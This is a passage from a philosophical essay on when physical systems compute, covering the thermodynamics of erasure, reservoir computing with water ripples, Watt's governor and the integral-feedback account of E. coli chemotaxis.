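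The minimum heat also depends on wiring. Two wires carrying copies of the same random bit hold only one bit together, so a device that resets them jointly can in principle do so while releasing as little as kT ln 2 of heat. Two separate devices, each connected to only one wire, must release at least 2 kT ln 2 in total. Timing can matter too, because a chip repeats the same physical step at every clock tick, but each step may change the probabilities of the chip's states, so hardware that suits one tick may not suit the next. *Thermodynamic characterization of message-passing* (2026) notes that the mismatch cost gives a lower limit on wasted heat that can be calculated from the machine's observable states alone. *Is stochastic thermodynamics the key to understanding the energy costs of computation?* (2023) reports that researchers have also applied these methods to finite automata and to transistors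 running at very low voltages.

These results give the realist some support that Landauer's principle alone doesn't. Which wires feed which components, and how often a step repeats, are facts about the machine that affect how much heat it gives off, whatever its states mean. Chalmers's requirement that each part of a computation have its own region of the system concerns the same kind of fact.

### Labels, groups and heat

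Swapping the labels 0 and 1 doesn't change the heat. A gate with two voltage bands loses 1.19 bits when its inputs are random, whether an engineer calls it AND or OR, because the swap changes the bands' names but not their probabilities. So we can't tell from the heat which symbol a voltage stands for.

Changing the grouping is more troublesome. Hemmo and Shenker describe a system, K, with two independent channels. Each channel takes an input in one of three voltage ranges, X, Y or Z, and produces an output in X or Y. The table shows one channel.

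| Input | Output | X is 0, Y and Z are 1 | X and Y are 0, Z is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Y | 0 → 1 | 0 → 0 |
| Y | X | 1 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Z | X | 1 → 0 | 1 → 0 |
| **Function** | | **NOT** | **Reset to 0** |

Under one grouping the channel loses no information, and under the other it erases a bit, so Landauer's principle seems both to require heat and not to require it for the same physical process. Hemmo and Shenker conclude that if both computations take place, the principle as usually stated is false. They consider amending it so that the minimum heat is either the sum of the minimums for all the computations a system performs or the minimum for the one that loses the most information. They reject both versions because someone could always attribute unexplained heat to a hidden computation, and the link between logic and heat would be practically lost.

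The unequal wells suggest a better answer. Suppose X, Y and Z are equally likely and take up equal room. The channel turns both Y and Z into X, whatever we call them. The input is Y or Z two-thirds of the time, and the channel then erases the one bit that distinguishes them, so the average loss is two-thirds of a bit. When we read the channel as a NOT gate, the logical loss is zero and the whole loss occurs among the states that stand for 1. When we read it as a reset, the logical loss is 0.92 bits, but the states that stand for 0 are more spread out afterwards, which offsets 0.25 bits of that loss. The total is 0.67 bits either way, so the minimum heat is the same.

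The simple rule of kT ln 2 per bit holds only if the room inside each group stays the same. It can't hold for both groupings of K, because X would have to be as big as Y and Z together, and Z as big as X and Y together, which is possible only if Y has zero size. Hemmo and Shenker's example therefore refutes the popular idea that logic alone determines the heat, but not the general rule that the heat must make up for all the entropy lost.

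Hemmo and Shenker's second, deeper argument concerns an erasure that leaves the surroundings in one of two conditions, neither of which reveals what the memory held. A device that measures which condition occurred can locate the system as precisely after the erasure as before it. Relative to that device, they say, entropy hasn't risen, yet the bit is gone. Someone who thinks erasure must raise entropy can reply that the device now holds a random record of its own, which somebody will have to erase. Hemmo and Shenker would presumably call this circular again, since it relies on the cost of erasure. They want a proof from fundamental physics that no such device is possible, and they know of none.

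### Choosing among the computations

Hemmo and Shenker (2022), in *The Multiple-Computations Theorem and the Physics of Singling Out a Computation*, argue that some systems carry out more than one computation during a single physical process. They call this claim the "multiple-computations theorem" and argue that it follows from statistical mechanics, which explains heat and pressure by the motions of particles. A gas has one exact microscopic state at any moment, but we can group its possible states by volume, by how the particles share energy, or in infinitely many other ways. Some groupings reveal regularities such as the gas laws. On their account, a system implements a computation when a grouping of its states reveals such a regularity in its motion, and several groupings can do this for the same motion.

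Hemmo and Shenker don't think a computer's surroundings can single out one computation. A neighbouring device may respond to some property of the computer, but the device has many properties too. Its electrical properties may be correlated with one feature of the computer and its gravitational properties with another. We would need a further device to determine which of them matters, and so on without end. Hemmo and Shenker stop this regress with the theory that mental states are identical with physical states of the brain. On this theory, some property of an observer's brain is the experience of seeing a word processor, and this makes word processing the laptop's computation relative to that observer.

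The regress is a problem only for someone who needs to find a single privileged computation. In the locust, one neighbour of the neuron's central zone can use a multiplication, and it can still be true that the zone also adds. Hemmo and Shenker say that a property is preferred "objectively and physically" relative to a measuring device that responds to it. A realist can accept this and say the same of a neighbouring cell, without appealing to experience. The realist then gives up the claim that physics singles out one computation, but keeps the claim that each computation is a fact about the system and its neighbours.

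### Is information physical?

Maroney and Timpson (2017), in *How is there a Physics of Information?*, reject Landauer's slogan that "information is physical". They point out that "information" is an abstract noun formed from a verb, and that information is what someone receives when somebody informs them of something. If a person encrypts a file and stores the key elsewhere, destroying either the file or the key makes the contents inaccessible, and it is hard to say where the information was.

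They still want to explain why processing information uses physical resources. They argue that a system processes information only if it meets five conditions. It must have physical states that can represent the logical ones, and someone must be able to set its starting state. Its changes must match the logical operation for every input, including inputs that nobody supplies. Someone must be able to read the result, and the process must tolerate errors. The resources used in setting and reading count towards the total, so nobody can leave out work by moving it into the encoding.

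The philosopher James Ladyman, one of the principle's defenders, thinks people need to be able to set and read a system only if they want to use it, and sees no obvious reason why a system that nobody can set or read couldn't compute. Maroney and Timpson reply by imagining a laptop that forms by chance in a cloud of interstellar dust, types a sentence of their paper and falls into a black hole. They say the laptop could process information but wasn't processing any, because nobody was being informed, and that a gate nobody uses is likewise neither an AND gate nor an OR gate.

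A thermostat is harder for them, because it controls a boiler and neither is a person. They suggest either treating talk of information here as a metaphor, or allowing that the boiler uses the thermostat to inform itself, provided that a human could take the boiler's place without changing the overall process. They worry that the second option might apply to everything. But their reasons for including setting and reading don't require a mind. The energy needed for processing can't be measured without including whatever supplies the inputs and uses the outputs, and a boiler can do both.

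In contrast, *A Physical Basis for Information* (2024) treats information itself as a physical structure. It characterises the lasting structures that carry information by the further structures and processes they reliably bring about, so nobody has to choose a description first. This would suit a realist, but the criterion may include too much. A riverbed lasts for centuries and reliably steers water, but few people would say it carries information about anything.

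### Heat without computing

The laws behind these energy minimums limit how every physical system can change, as Wolpert and Korbel say of the results from stochastic thermodynamics. A marble released from the left or the right side of a bowl ends up at the bottom either way, so you can't tell from its final position which side it started on. A five-gram marble that falls five centimetres releases nearly 10¹⁸ times the Landauer minimum, but nobody thinks the bowl is a computer. The motorised light switch counts presses by changing sides each time. Each side can be reached only from the other, so there is no minimum energy the operation must release. The physicist Charles Bennett showed that any computation can in principle run on reversible steps like these. Losing bits is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for computing.

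A realist can claim that measuring heat sometimes proves a computational description wrong. If a biologist says that a molecular switch with two states of equal entropy erases one random bit per cycle at 300 kelvin, but measurements show that it releases only 10⁻²¹ joules per cycle, the biologist is mistaken. A switch that releases so little heat can erase at most about a third of a bit per cycle. This result doesn't depend on what the states stand for or on whether anyone finds the description useful. More heat wouldn't confirm the description, since friction produces heat too, and the same limit would apply to a switch that nobody had ever thought of as a memory.

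## A bucket of water used as a computer

In 2003 Chrisantha Fernando and Sampsa Sojakka, two computer scientists at the University of Sussex, used ripples in a tank of water to solve a logic problem and to tell the spoken words "zero" and "one" apart. They called the device the "liquid brain". Unlike a logic gate, water wasn't designed to process anything. So if the water was computing, a material can compute without being made for that purpose. Otherwise, another part of the experiment did the computing.

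### Ripples and a perceptron

*Analogue and Physical Reservoir Computing Using Water Waves* (Maksymov, 2023) describes a small transparent tank of water with electric motors that shook its sides and could start waves at eight places. The signals that drove the motors were the inputs. Light passing through the water cast a pattern, which a camera recorded five times a second at 320 by 240 pixels. Software then filtered each frame and condensed it into a list of numbers.

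The numbers went to a perceptron, the simplest kind of artificial neuron. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results, and returns 1 if the total is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. Fernando and Sojakka left the water as it was and trained only the perceptron, adjusting its weights until it gave the right answer as often as possible.

The logic problem was exclusive-or, which returns 1 when its two inputs differ. According to *Reservoir Computing* (2025), this is the most famous function that a perceptron can't learn by itself. A perceptron with inputs x and y returns 1 when ax + by is greater than c, where a and b are its weights, and 0 otherwise. To compute exclusive-or, it must return 0 when both inputs are 0, so c can't be negative. It must also return 1 when only one input is 1, so a and b must each be greater than c. But then a + b is greater than 2c, and therefore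 greater than c, so any perceptron that gets the other cases right wrongly returns 1 when both inputs are 1.

With the water, the right motor ran for one mixed pair of inputs and the left motor for the other. Both ran for 1 and 1, and neither ran for 0 and 0. The camera therefore recorded four patterns, one of them still water. If the waves from the two motors arrived exactly out of step at some spot, either motor alone would make the water there bob up and down, but with both running the waves would cancel and the water would stay still. The amount of bobbing at that spot would already be the answer to exclusive-or, and the perceptron would only have to pass it on. Fernando and Sojakka admitted that the method was excessive, comparing the addition of 700 extra dimensions, the numbers taken from the water, to using "a machete to garnish canapes".

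For the speech test they had 20 recordings of each word from a single speaker. They split the sounds into frequencies and used these to drive the motors. The perceptron correctly classified about 99 per cent of its training examples when given the ripples, compared with about 75 per cent when given the sound data without the water.

### Reservoir computing

The experiment uses reservoir computing, a method researchers developed in the early 2000s to avoid a difficulty in training recurrent neural networks. The units in these networks feed back into one another, so the network's present state depends on earlier inputs. Nakajima (2020) explains in *Physical reservoir computing* that adjusting every connection is slow and often unstable. In reservoir computing, the experimenter usually leaves the network, called the reservoir, unchanged and trains only a readout, which turns the reservoir's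 state into an answer. Finding the weights of a simple readout takes one round of ordinary statistical fitting.

If x(t) is the state of the reservoir at time t and u(t) is the input, then

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)),

and the answer is approximately ψ(x(t)). The experimenter chooses ψ, the readout, and leaves f to the reservoir. Nothing in these equations requires the reservoir to be a neural network, so a tank of water can take its place.

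The reservoir must respond in the same way whenever it receives the same series of inputs. An experimenter can achieve this without setting every ripple in advance by using a system with the echo state property, meaning that the effect of its starting state gradually fades. The state then depends only on recent inputs, and we can write x(t) = φ(u(t−1), u(t−2), …), where the reservoir determines the function φ. Putnam's argument relied on a rock that never returns to an earlier state, whereas a tank of water goes still when the motors stop, so an experimenter can repeat a trial and check whether the response is the same.

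Thomas Natschläger, Wolfgang Maass and Henry Markram had already suggested using a cup of coffee in this way. Someone stirs the coffee with a spoon or drops in sugar cubes while a camera films the surface. A computer must report how many cubes fell in during the last two seconds, but it has no memory and sees only the current frame. It can succeed only if different recent events leave the surface looking different. It must also give the same answer, two, for "spoon, cube, cube" and "cube, spoon, cube", although their ripples differ.

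### How much of the work the readout does

*Reservoir Computing Benchmarks* (2024) says that reading the answer to exclusive-or from the bucket takes a great deal of processing. The camera, the software and the perceptron may therefore have done the computing, and the water may have contributed nothing. Nakajima suggests a way to check. If the readout only adds up weighted measurements of the present state of the reservoir (here, the water), it can't supply memory or combine inputs except by adding them. Any memory or other way of combining inputs that the task requires must have come from the reservoir.

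The bucket doesn't quite pass this check, because the camera and the filter stood between the water and the perceptron. When ripples are small, their heights add up. At the spot where the waves cancel, one motor might raise the water by a millimetre just as the other lowers it by a millimetre. A perceptron that received only heights could then do no more than one that received the inputs, since the pattern for both motors would be the sum of the patterns for each. My explanation of the bobbing worked because it counted the size of the movement and ignored its direction. If the waves only added, the camera or the software must have ignored the direction. Real waves don't add perfectly, and Maksymov regards this as an advantage of liquids over electronics. So the water may have done part of the work, but to find out how much, someone would have to measure the heights and give them straight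 to a perceptron.

Exclusive-or is also an easy test for a reservoir that supplies 700 numbers. As long as the four patterns don't add up in this simple way, a perceptron can find weights for any assignment of 0s and 1s to them, so the same ripples would work for AND, OR and every other function of two inputs. The water supplied four patterns that the perceptron could tell apart, and the weights determined which function was computed.

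The speech result has a similar weakness. A perceptron with more weights than examples can usually match any set of answers, even random ones. A high score on the training examples is therefore a little like Putnam's match between a rock and an automaton, because the experimenter fitted the mapping to cases that had already happened. A high score on recordings not used in training would be much better evidence that the ripples preserve the difference between the two words.

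Still, comparing results with and without the water is the right kind of test. Aaronson tested the chess-playing waterfall by asking what the translator could do alone, and Fernando and Sojakka's perceptron, which is the translator here, did worse without the water. The result depends on how weak the translator is. A perceptron that also receives the product xy can solve exclusive-or without any water, because x + y − 2xy is 1 when the inputs differ and 0 when they don't. But for a given readout, how much the water adds can be measured.

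The material can also change how the work is divided between the physical system and the readout. Nakajima describes work by Helmut Hauser and colleagues, who modelled a robot's body as a network of masses and springs. With ordinary linear springs, the body supplied the memory, but the readout had to do everything that couldn't be done by adding. With nonlinear springs, the body did both, and the readout only had to add. Maksymov gives a similar example from a simulation of fluid flowing past a cylinder. The flow retained the most information about earlier inputs at about the speed where vortices began to form behind the cylinder. That speed depends on the fluid and the cylinder, not on the choice of task.

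A realist can therefore say that the water computes φ, the function from recent inputs to ripples, and that the perceptron uses the ripples to compute exclusive-or or recognize a word. But every system that responds to its surroundings, and in which the effects of past inputs gradually fade, has such a function, including a pond in the rain. If having one is enough for computing, then computing is very common, and calling a pond a computer adds little to a description of its waves.

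### One grain and two gates

Because training affects only the readout, several readouts can use one reservoir at the same time without interfering with one another. The roboticist Josh Bongard and his colleagues went further with a simulated material made of packed grains, in which vibration represents 1 and stillness represents 0. They used an evolutionary search, which keeps the best designs and varies them, to find a packing in which one grain acts as two NAND gates at once. (A NAND gate returns 0 only if both inputs are 1.) Each gate works at its own frequency, so the frequency a reader tunes to determines which gate's answer they get from the grain.

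Shagrir's three-band device also gave two answers, but there the two readers assigned different symbols to the same voltage. Here they measure different frequencies in one movement, as two radios can pick up different stations from one aerial. Bongard and the biologist Michael Levin take an observer-centred view of such cases. But how strongly the grain shakes at each frequency doesn't depend on whether anyone measures it, and neither answer excludes the other. The readers do determine which answer has any further effect.

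### A diagram that has to commute

Unusual computers like these led Horsman, Stepney and colleagues to propose a general test in *When does a physical system compute?* (2013). They thought researchers had been too quick to say that a stone or a soap bubble had solved a problem. Their theory starts from how physicists test their own ideas.

Suppose p is a physical system, such as a falling ball. A theory of the system allows a physicist to represent it by something abstract, R(p), such as a height and a speed. The physicist can then proceed in two ways. One is to calculate, applying the theory's rule C to the height and speed. The other is to let the ball fall, which takes it from p to a later physical state H(p), and then to represent that state as a height and speed too. The theory passes if the two results are close enough:

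|C(R(p)) − R(H(p))| < ε.

Horsman and colleagues draw the four states as the corners of a square, with the abstract states above and the physical ones below. The diagram "commutes" when both routes around the square end at the same state. How small ε must be depends on the purpose. A student repeating a standard measurement can accept a larger error than a team looking for a new particle. R is not a mathematical function like C, because it connects an actual ball with a description of one.

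Once the diagram has commuted in enough tests, people can skip one of the routes. An engineer who trusts a theory of bridges can calculate whether a bridge will stand before anyone builds it. Someone using a computer runs a physical system instead of doing the calculation. To add the binary numbers 01 and 10, the user encodes them as voltages, lets the circuit run, and decodes the final voltages as 11. Horsman and colleagues define physical computing as using a physical system "to predict the outcome of an abstract evolution", which reverses the scientific practice of using a theory to predict what a physical system will do.

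Encoding a pair of numbers means making a circuit that stands for that pair, and this takes more than a theory that describes any given circuit as a pair of numbers. Engineers can do it only because they have tested the theory on many circuits. So Horsman and colleagues require four things of a computer: a theory of the device that people have tested in the relevant conditions, a way of encoding and decoding, at least one basic operation that turns inputs into outputs, and diagrams that commute for all of these.

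These requirements exclude Putnam's rock, because a mapping fitted afterwards can't be used to predict anything. They also exclude some more plausible cases. A soap film stretched between pegs sometimes settles into a longer network than the shortest one that joins them and stays there, so relying on it can produce a wrong answer, although people often say that it finds the shortest network. A slime mould can find short paths too, but nobody understands the biology well enough to say whether a larger mould would solve a larger problem.

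Horsman and colleagues suggest looking at what people do when the theory's prediction and the device's result disagree. People who revise the theory are doing an experiment, and people who redesign the device are doing engineering. They are computing only when they can rely on the device's answer. By this standard, Fernando and Sojakka's exclusive-or comes close to computing, because they could try all four pairs of inputs and then had to assume only that the water would keep behaving the same way. Their speech test looks more like an experiment on water, because they had no theory of the ripples to predict what would happen with another speaker or a larger tank.

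I think the demand for a tested theory confuses a fact about the device, whether it gives the right answers, with a fact about people, how confident they are. If computing required confidence, the tank could start to compute when somebody published a convincing paper about it, even though nothing in the tank had changed. A realist can keep the diagram and treat the tests as our way of finding out whether a system computes.

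### Someone to encode and decode

A good theory makes the diagram commute for a falling ball as well as for a computer, so a commuting diagram alone doesn't distinguish them. Horsman and colleagues say that a physical system computes when something uses it to solve a problem, by encoding the problem in the system and decoding the result. They call this user the computational entity. In their view, a system without one is only changing according to physical laws.

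Horsman and colleagues insist that computing is objective, though their account may sound like Searle's view that it depends on an observer. When a student works out a sum on a calculator, somebody watching can investigate whether the student is entering numbers and reading answers, and can be wrong about it. The entity needn't be human or conscious, since a computer program could use a calculator too. People can also be part of the machine rather than the entity using it. When "computer" was a job, groups of people each carried out small steps of a long calculation without knowing what it was for, and the users were the scientists who set the problem.

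Horsman and colleagues also consider a cat that walks over a keyboard and happens to type a correct program for solving an equation. They say the cat isn't solving the equation, because cats can't encode or decode anything so complex. Egyptian hieroglyphs raise the opposite problem, since nobody could read them for centuries. Horsman and colleagues think an inscription was only potentially a communication during that time, and that a computer likewise isn't computing if its user leaves before reading the answer.

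That last verdict is hard to accept. If a laptop finishes a calculation overnight and its owner dies before morning, it seems odd to say the laptop wasn't calculating, since everything inside it would have happened the same way if the owner had lived. Horsman and colleagues can reply that communication also requires someone to receive the message, but when a letter never arrives, it's natural to say that the writing took place and the communication failed. Their account describes using a computer better than it describes what the computer does while someone uses it.

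Dehghani (2024), in *When Does a Physical System Compute?*, objects instead that the theory doesn't specify what restricts the mapping between physical and abstract states. The demand for prediction excludes mappings invented afterwards, but not a fixed mapping that does most of the computation in advance, like the operator who multiplies two numbers and sets a dial to the answer. The same worry applies to the bucket, because its decoding includes a camera, a filter and a trained perceptron, and the diagram commutes however the computation is divided among them.

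### A governor and its engine

If a computer needs a user, a machine that regulates another machine is a difficult case. In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder used the governor of a steam engine as an example of control without computing. James Watt's governor had two heavy balls on hinged arms, which the engine spun around an upright shaft. When the engine sped up, the balls swung outwards and rose, raising a collar on the shaft that partly closed the steam valve. When a heavier load slowed the engine, the balls dropped and the valve opened. In the simplest design, at a steady speed, the balls hang a distance g/ω² below the hinge, where g is the acceleration due to gravity and ω is the rotation speed in radians per second. That is about 25 centimetres at 60 turns a minute and about 21 at 66.

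Van Gelder contrasted this with an imaginary governor that would measure the speed, compare it with a target, calculate a correction and then move the valve. In Watt's governor, the arms and the engine affect each other continuously, so there is no such sequence of steps. Van Gelder suggested that thinking might work the same way. He also denied that the angle of the arms represents the engine's speed, since "mere correlation does not make something a representation". Even the correlation fails when the load has just changed and the arms are still falling, which is when the governor matters most. The test he proposed is whether describing a system in terms of representations helps to explain it.

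Horsman, Stepney and colleagues (2026), in *When does a control system compute?*, conclude instead that the governor computes, as does every other control system. In the governor, the height of the collar stands for the engine's speed, the design of the linkages fixes a target height, and the valve moves according to the difference between the two. The same diagram fits a digital thermostat and one that switches a heater on and off with a coil of two metals. It also fits a driver who keeps adjusting a car's heating by hand, in which case the driver is the computer. A toaster that runs for a set time without checking the bread does not compute while it toasts.

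They identify the user as the thing under control, so the steam engine uses the governor. More precisely, the engine stands in for the engineer who designed the system. They answer van Gelder's point about the falling arms by noting that the parts take time to move, and that a delay between input and output doesn't stop a system from computing. They also argue that the governor passes his test, because treating the collar's height as a representation of the speed lets us understand why the engineer chose those linkages and group governors, thermostats and digital controllers into a single class.

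The first reason is good, because an engineer who wanted a different speed would change the linkages. The second assumes the point in dispute. Van Gelder agrees that governors and digital controllers both regulate things, but denies that they do it the same way.

The engine is also an unlikely user. Horsman and colleagues denied that the cat solves an equation because the encoding was beyond it, and an engine encodes its speed only in the sense that it spins the arms. So their argument must depend on the engineer. When rain raises a lake with a low bank at one end, more water spills over the bank and the level falls again. This feedback keeps the level nearly steady, but the lake has no engineer. If lacking an engineer stops it from computing, no living thing should compute either. Yet Horsman and colleagues accept that a bacterium can be its own user, so something other than an engineer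 must be able to fill the role.

Their verdict weakens van Gelder's argument, which needed an uncontroversial example of a system that controls without computing. But it doesn't show that brains compute, and it makes the claim that they do less informative, since on this view a coil of metal on the wall would compute too.

### Putting the readout inside the system

In a 2026 paper, Dehghani proposes a stricter standard. He keeps the idea that computing involves a readout but requires the readout to be part of the physical system. His main example is a droplet bouncing on a vibrating bath of liquid. Each bounce writes a record by making a wave that fades slowly. The droplet reads this record when the slope of the leftover waves pushes it along, so its past path affects where it goes next. Stéphane Perrard, Emmanuel Fort and Yves Couder found that when they shifted the timing of the bounces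 by half a cycle, the droplet went back along its earlier path and its new waves cancelled the old ones, erasing the record.

Dehghani separates three things that such a system might have. The first is memory, which means only that its present state carries traces of its past. The second is a computation, which requires a grouping that yields a rule and withstands noise, as the light switch's does. The third is autonomy, which requires some part of the system to select what happens next. If yₙ is the state of that part at step n and C(yₙ) is the operation it selects, then

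xₙ₊₁ = F_C(yₙ)(xₙ),

where F with a given subscript is the physical change that the operation causes. The droplet has memory, but nobody has found a set of well-separated states in it that follow a rule. It isn't autonomous either, since the experimenters chose when to shift the bounces.

By the same standard, a thrown rock doesn't compute its path, because nothing in the rock groups its positions into states that stay distinct and follow an abstract rule. Billiard balls can compute if someone sets up walls and starting positions so that their collisions work as logic gates. The arrangement of the table then keeps the right states apart.

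The bucket has memory, but only for a short time. Suppose the ripples lose a fifth of their height between one frame and the next, and two different inputs at first produce ripples that differ by ten times the smallest difference the camera can detect. After n frames the difference is 0.8ⁿ of what it was, so after about ten frames, or two seconds, it is too small for the camera to detect, and a later readout couldn't distinguish the inputs.

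Whether the bucket meets the second condition depends on what we count as part of it. The water moves continuously from one pattern to another, and only the perceptron divides the patterns into those that mean 0 and those that mean 1. With the perceptron included, the system gives the right answer for each of the four pairs of inputs, and the experimenters could check how much noise it tolerates. So the water, camera and perceptron together carry out exclusive-or, but the water alone does not. This difference between the two systems is a physical fact.

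The bucket fails the third condition even with the perceptron included. Dehghani writes that a detector that an external camera merely observes is not enough, and neither is a label that an observer assigns. The output of Fernando and Sojakka's perceptron went to the people in the room and had no effect on the water. Dehghani says the readout in standard reservoir computing is external in this way.

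Nakajima's research includes a case that comes closer. He and his colleagues built a soft silicone arm modelled on an octopus's, with ten sensors that measured its bending every 0.03 seconds. They used the arm as a reservoir, with motor commands as its input and sensor readings as its state. When they fed the readout's answer back as the next command, the arm's current shape helped determine its next movement. The arm and readout together selected their own operations, though the researchers had to train the readout first.

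The governor meets the third condition but not the second. The height of its collar determines how much steam the engine receives next, so the governor and engine together determine their own next operation. But the collar moves smoothly, with no separate groups of heights. If we give each height its own abstract state, the rule will always fit, as it does for any system that we map onto a copy of itself. A thermostat with an on-off switch has two separate states and meets both conditions, although its computation is very simple. Dehghani accepts results like this, giving the example of a two-state controller that switches state at every step, which is autonomous but computes nothing of interest.

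His third condition therefore concerns who or what is in control, so it would be a mistake to use it to decide whether something computes. Fernando and Sojakka could have met it by adding a wire from the perceptron's output to a motor. The setup would then have controlled its own next ripples, but it would have worked out exclusive-or exactly as before.

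## A bacterium swimming towards food

Unlike the bucket of water, the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* does not need people to supply its inputs or use its answers. It detects chemicals in the fluid around it and swims towards those that usually come with food, which biologists call chemotaxis. They understand the chemistry of chemotaxis better than that of almost any other behaviour, yet many also describe it as a calculation. It is therefore a good case for finding out what a computational description adds once the chemistry is known.

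### Runs, tumbles and methyl groups

*E. coli* swims by turning long filaments that work as propellers. When its motors turn anticlockwise, the cell "runs" in a fairly straight line for about a second. When a few motors switch to clockwise, the filaments separate and the cell "tumbles" for about a tenth of a second, then sets off in a new, random direction. The cell can't steer, but it tumbles less often while conditions are improving, so its runs towards food last longer than its runs away from it.

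To swim towards food, a bacterium has to detect whether conditions are improving, but it is too small to compare the concentration of food at its two ends. Endres (2026), in *Is E. coli good at chemotaxis?*, explains that random jostling turns the cell round before it could measure such a slight difference. Instead, the cell compares the concentration now with that of a few seconds ago, which requires a memory.

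Biocircuits' *Exact adaptation in the chemotaxis pathway*, a chapter of an online textbook, describes how food affects the cell's motors. Receptors in the cell's membrane are attached to an enzyme named CheA. When CheA is active, it passes phosphate groups to a small protein, CheY, which drifts to the motors and makes them turn clockwise, so the cell tumbles. When an attractant (any chemical the cell swims towards) binds to the receptors, CheA becomes less active. Less CheY then carries phosphate, and the cell tumbles less often.

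The memory consists of methyl groups, small clusters of atoms attached to the receptors. The enzyme CheR adds them, which makes CheA more active, and the enzyme CheB removes them. CheA also passes phosphate to CheB, which makes CheB work faster.

When the attractant suddenly becomes more concentrated and stays that way, CheA becomes less active and the cell tumbles less. But CheB works more slowly while CheR keeps adding methyl groups, so these groups build up and CheA gradually recovers. After a few seconds, or several minutes if the change was large, the cell tumbles as often as it did before. This recovery is called adaptation, and *E. coli* can adapt to concentrations that differ by a factor of 100,000. Without it, a high concentration would keep CheA switched off, and the cell couldn't detect any further rise.

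### A subtraction and a running total

One computational description says that the cell estimates a rate of change. Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2021), in *E. coli chemotaxis is information-limited*, define the signal that matters to the cell as

s(t) = d/dt log c(t),

where c is the concentration of attractant along the cell's path. Because of the logarithm, only relative changes count, so a rise from 10 to 11 units matters as much as a rise from 100 to 110.

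CheA's activity roughly tracks this quantity. In a later study, Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2024), in *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules*, fixed cells in place, changed the concentration around them in small steps, and recorded how CheA responded. Apart from noise, the responses fitted the formula

activity = resting level − G × (short average − long average),

where G is a constant for a given background concentration. Both averages are of the rate at which attractant molecules reach the cell. The short one covers a small fraction of a second, and the long one about the last seven seconds, with recent moments counting most. At a steady concentration the two averages are equal, so the activity stays at its resting level. If the arrival rate climbs by 100 molecules per second every second, the long average lags behind the short one by about 700 molecules per second, and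 if it climbs twice as fast, the lag doubles. The difference between the averages therefore measures how fast the concentration is rising.

The other computational description concerns adaptation. Negative feedback can correct an error in proportion to its present size, its rate of change, or its accumulated total (Quanta Magazine, 2019). James Watt's steam governor responds to the present size. Under a heavier load the valve has to stay further open, which requires the balls to hang lower, so the engine settles at a slightly lower speed than before. Integral feedback responds to the accumulated total and removes the error completely, because the total keeps changing until no error is left. In *E. coli* the error is the difference between how often the cell is tumbling and how often it tumbles at rest. *Biochemical integral feedback control* (2025) describes the methyl groups as the cell's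 store of the accumulated error.

A simplified chemical model shows how this works. Suppose that CheR adds methyl groups at a constant rate R, and that CheB removes them only from active receptors. If M is the number of methyl groups and A the number of active receptors, then

dM/dt = R − B × A/(K + A),

where B is the fastest rate at which CheB can work and K is the number of active receptors at which it works at half that rate. The number of methyl groups stops changing when A = K × R/(B − R). The concentration of attractant doesn't appear in this expression, so the activity always returns to the same level.

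The result depends on CheB removing methyl groups only from active receptors. If it also removed them from inactive receptors, the final activity would depend on the attractant concentration. The right amounts of CheR and CheB could still make the activity return to its old level after one particular change in concentration, but not after others. Biologists call such a model fine-tuned.

Every term in the equation describes chemistry, and calling M a running total adds no new term. If the computational description adds anything, it must do so through the predictions it lets biologists make.

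### Changing the amount of an enzyme

In the simplified model, if B is 4 and R is 1, the number of active receptors settles at K/3. If the cell makes twice as much CheR, R becomes 2 and the number settles at K. The cell then tumbles more often at rest, but after a rise in attractant its tumbling rate still returns exactly to the new resting level. In a fine-tuned model, a change like this would make the adaptation inexact.

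Naama Barkai and Stanislas Leibler examined this in 1997 by simulating a fuller model on a computer, in which each receptor could carry several methyl groups. They altered the model's reaction rates and enzyme levels at random, thousands of times, and checked whether the activity still recovered after a sudden rise in attractant. They scored each alteration by multiplying the changes in all the quantities, so doubling ten of them counted as roughly a thousandfold change. Biocircuits reports that adaptation could remain fairly exact even when the total change was 10,000-fold or more. But the time adaptation took varied a great deal.

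Alon, Surette and colleagues (1999) tested the prediction in living cells. They engineered *E. coli* so that a chemical called IPTG controlled how much CheR the cells made, then filmed the cells before and after adding a large dose of attractant. In the data that Biocircuits reproduces, as CheR increased from about 0.4 to 5.7 times its normal level, the resting rate of tumbling rose from about 0.2 to 0.65 times a second, and the time needed to adapt fell from 22 minutes to one. But the measure of how exactly the cells adapted stayed between about 0.8 and 1.2, where 1 is perfect, with no steady trend.

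The experiment is strong evidence against fine-tuning. It is weaker evidence for the computational description, because Barkai and Leibler had reasoned from enzymes and reaction rates. Tau-Mu Yi, John Doyle and colleagues showed later, in 2000, that the model contains integral feedback.

Their work added generality. Doyle told Quanta Magazine that the proof that integral feedback is what makes exact adaptation robust "is an old theorem in control theory". The theorem isn't specific to the chemistry of methyl groups. So a biologist who finds another cell that adapts exactly, even when its enzyme levels change, has good reason to look for something in it that stores a running total before working out its chemistry. The chemical equations for *E. coli* alone wouldn't justify this expectation.

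The description has also held up when modellers changed the chemical details. Hansen, Endres and Wingreen (2008), in *Chemotaxis in Escherichia coli*, modelled receptors in tightly linked groups, where an enzyme attached to one receptor also acts on its neighbours, reaching five to seven receptor pairs in all. Their model still adapts precisely over several orders of magnitude of concentration, and it explains why cells respond differently to the attractants aspartate and serine. Real cells adapt less exactly to serine, so a perfect running total is an idealisation.

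### How much a bacterium finds out

Treating chemotaxis as the estimation of a signal also gives a limit on speed. In 2021, Mattingly and colleagues calculated how fast a swimmer that runs and tumbles can climb a shallow gradient if its motors receive a given amount of information about s. The maximum speed grows with the square root of the information rate, and 0.01 bits a second is enough to climb at about 6 per cent of swimming speed. A cell would need about one bit per run to know whether it was heading the right way. With 0.01 bits of information about an even yes-or-no question, someone can guess correctly only about 56 per cent of the time.

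To measure how much information real cells get, the researchers first filmed swimming cells to see what changes in concentration the cells encounter. They then measured CheA's responses to 10 per cent changes in attractant in 442 cells fixed in place, and its random fluctuations in 262. The information rate was 0.22 bits a second multiplied by the square of the gradient's steepness per millimetre, or about 0.002 bits a second in the shallowest gradient they used and 0.035 in the steepest. Cells timed climbing these gradients reached about 66 per cent of the maximum speed possible with the information that CheA carried.

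If cells had been measured climbing the gradient faster than the limit allows, they would have had to be getting information by some other route, and the description of what CheA does in chemotaxis would have been incomplete.

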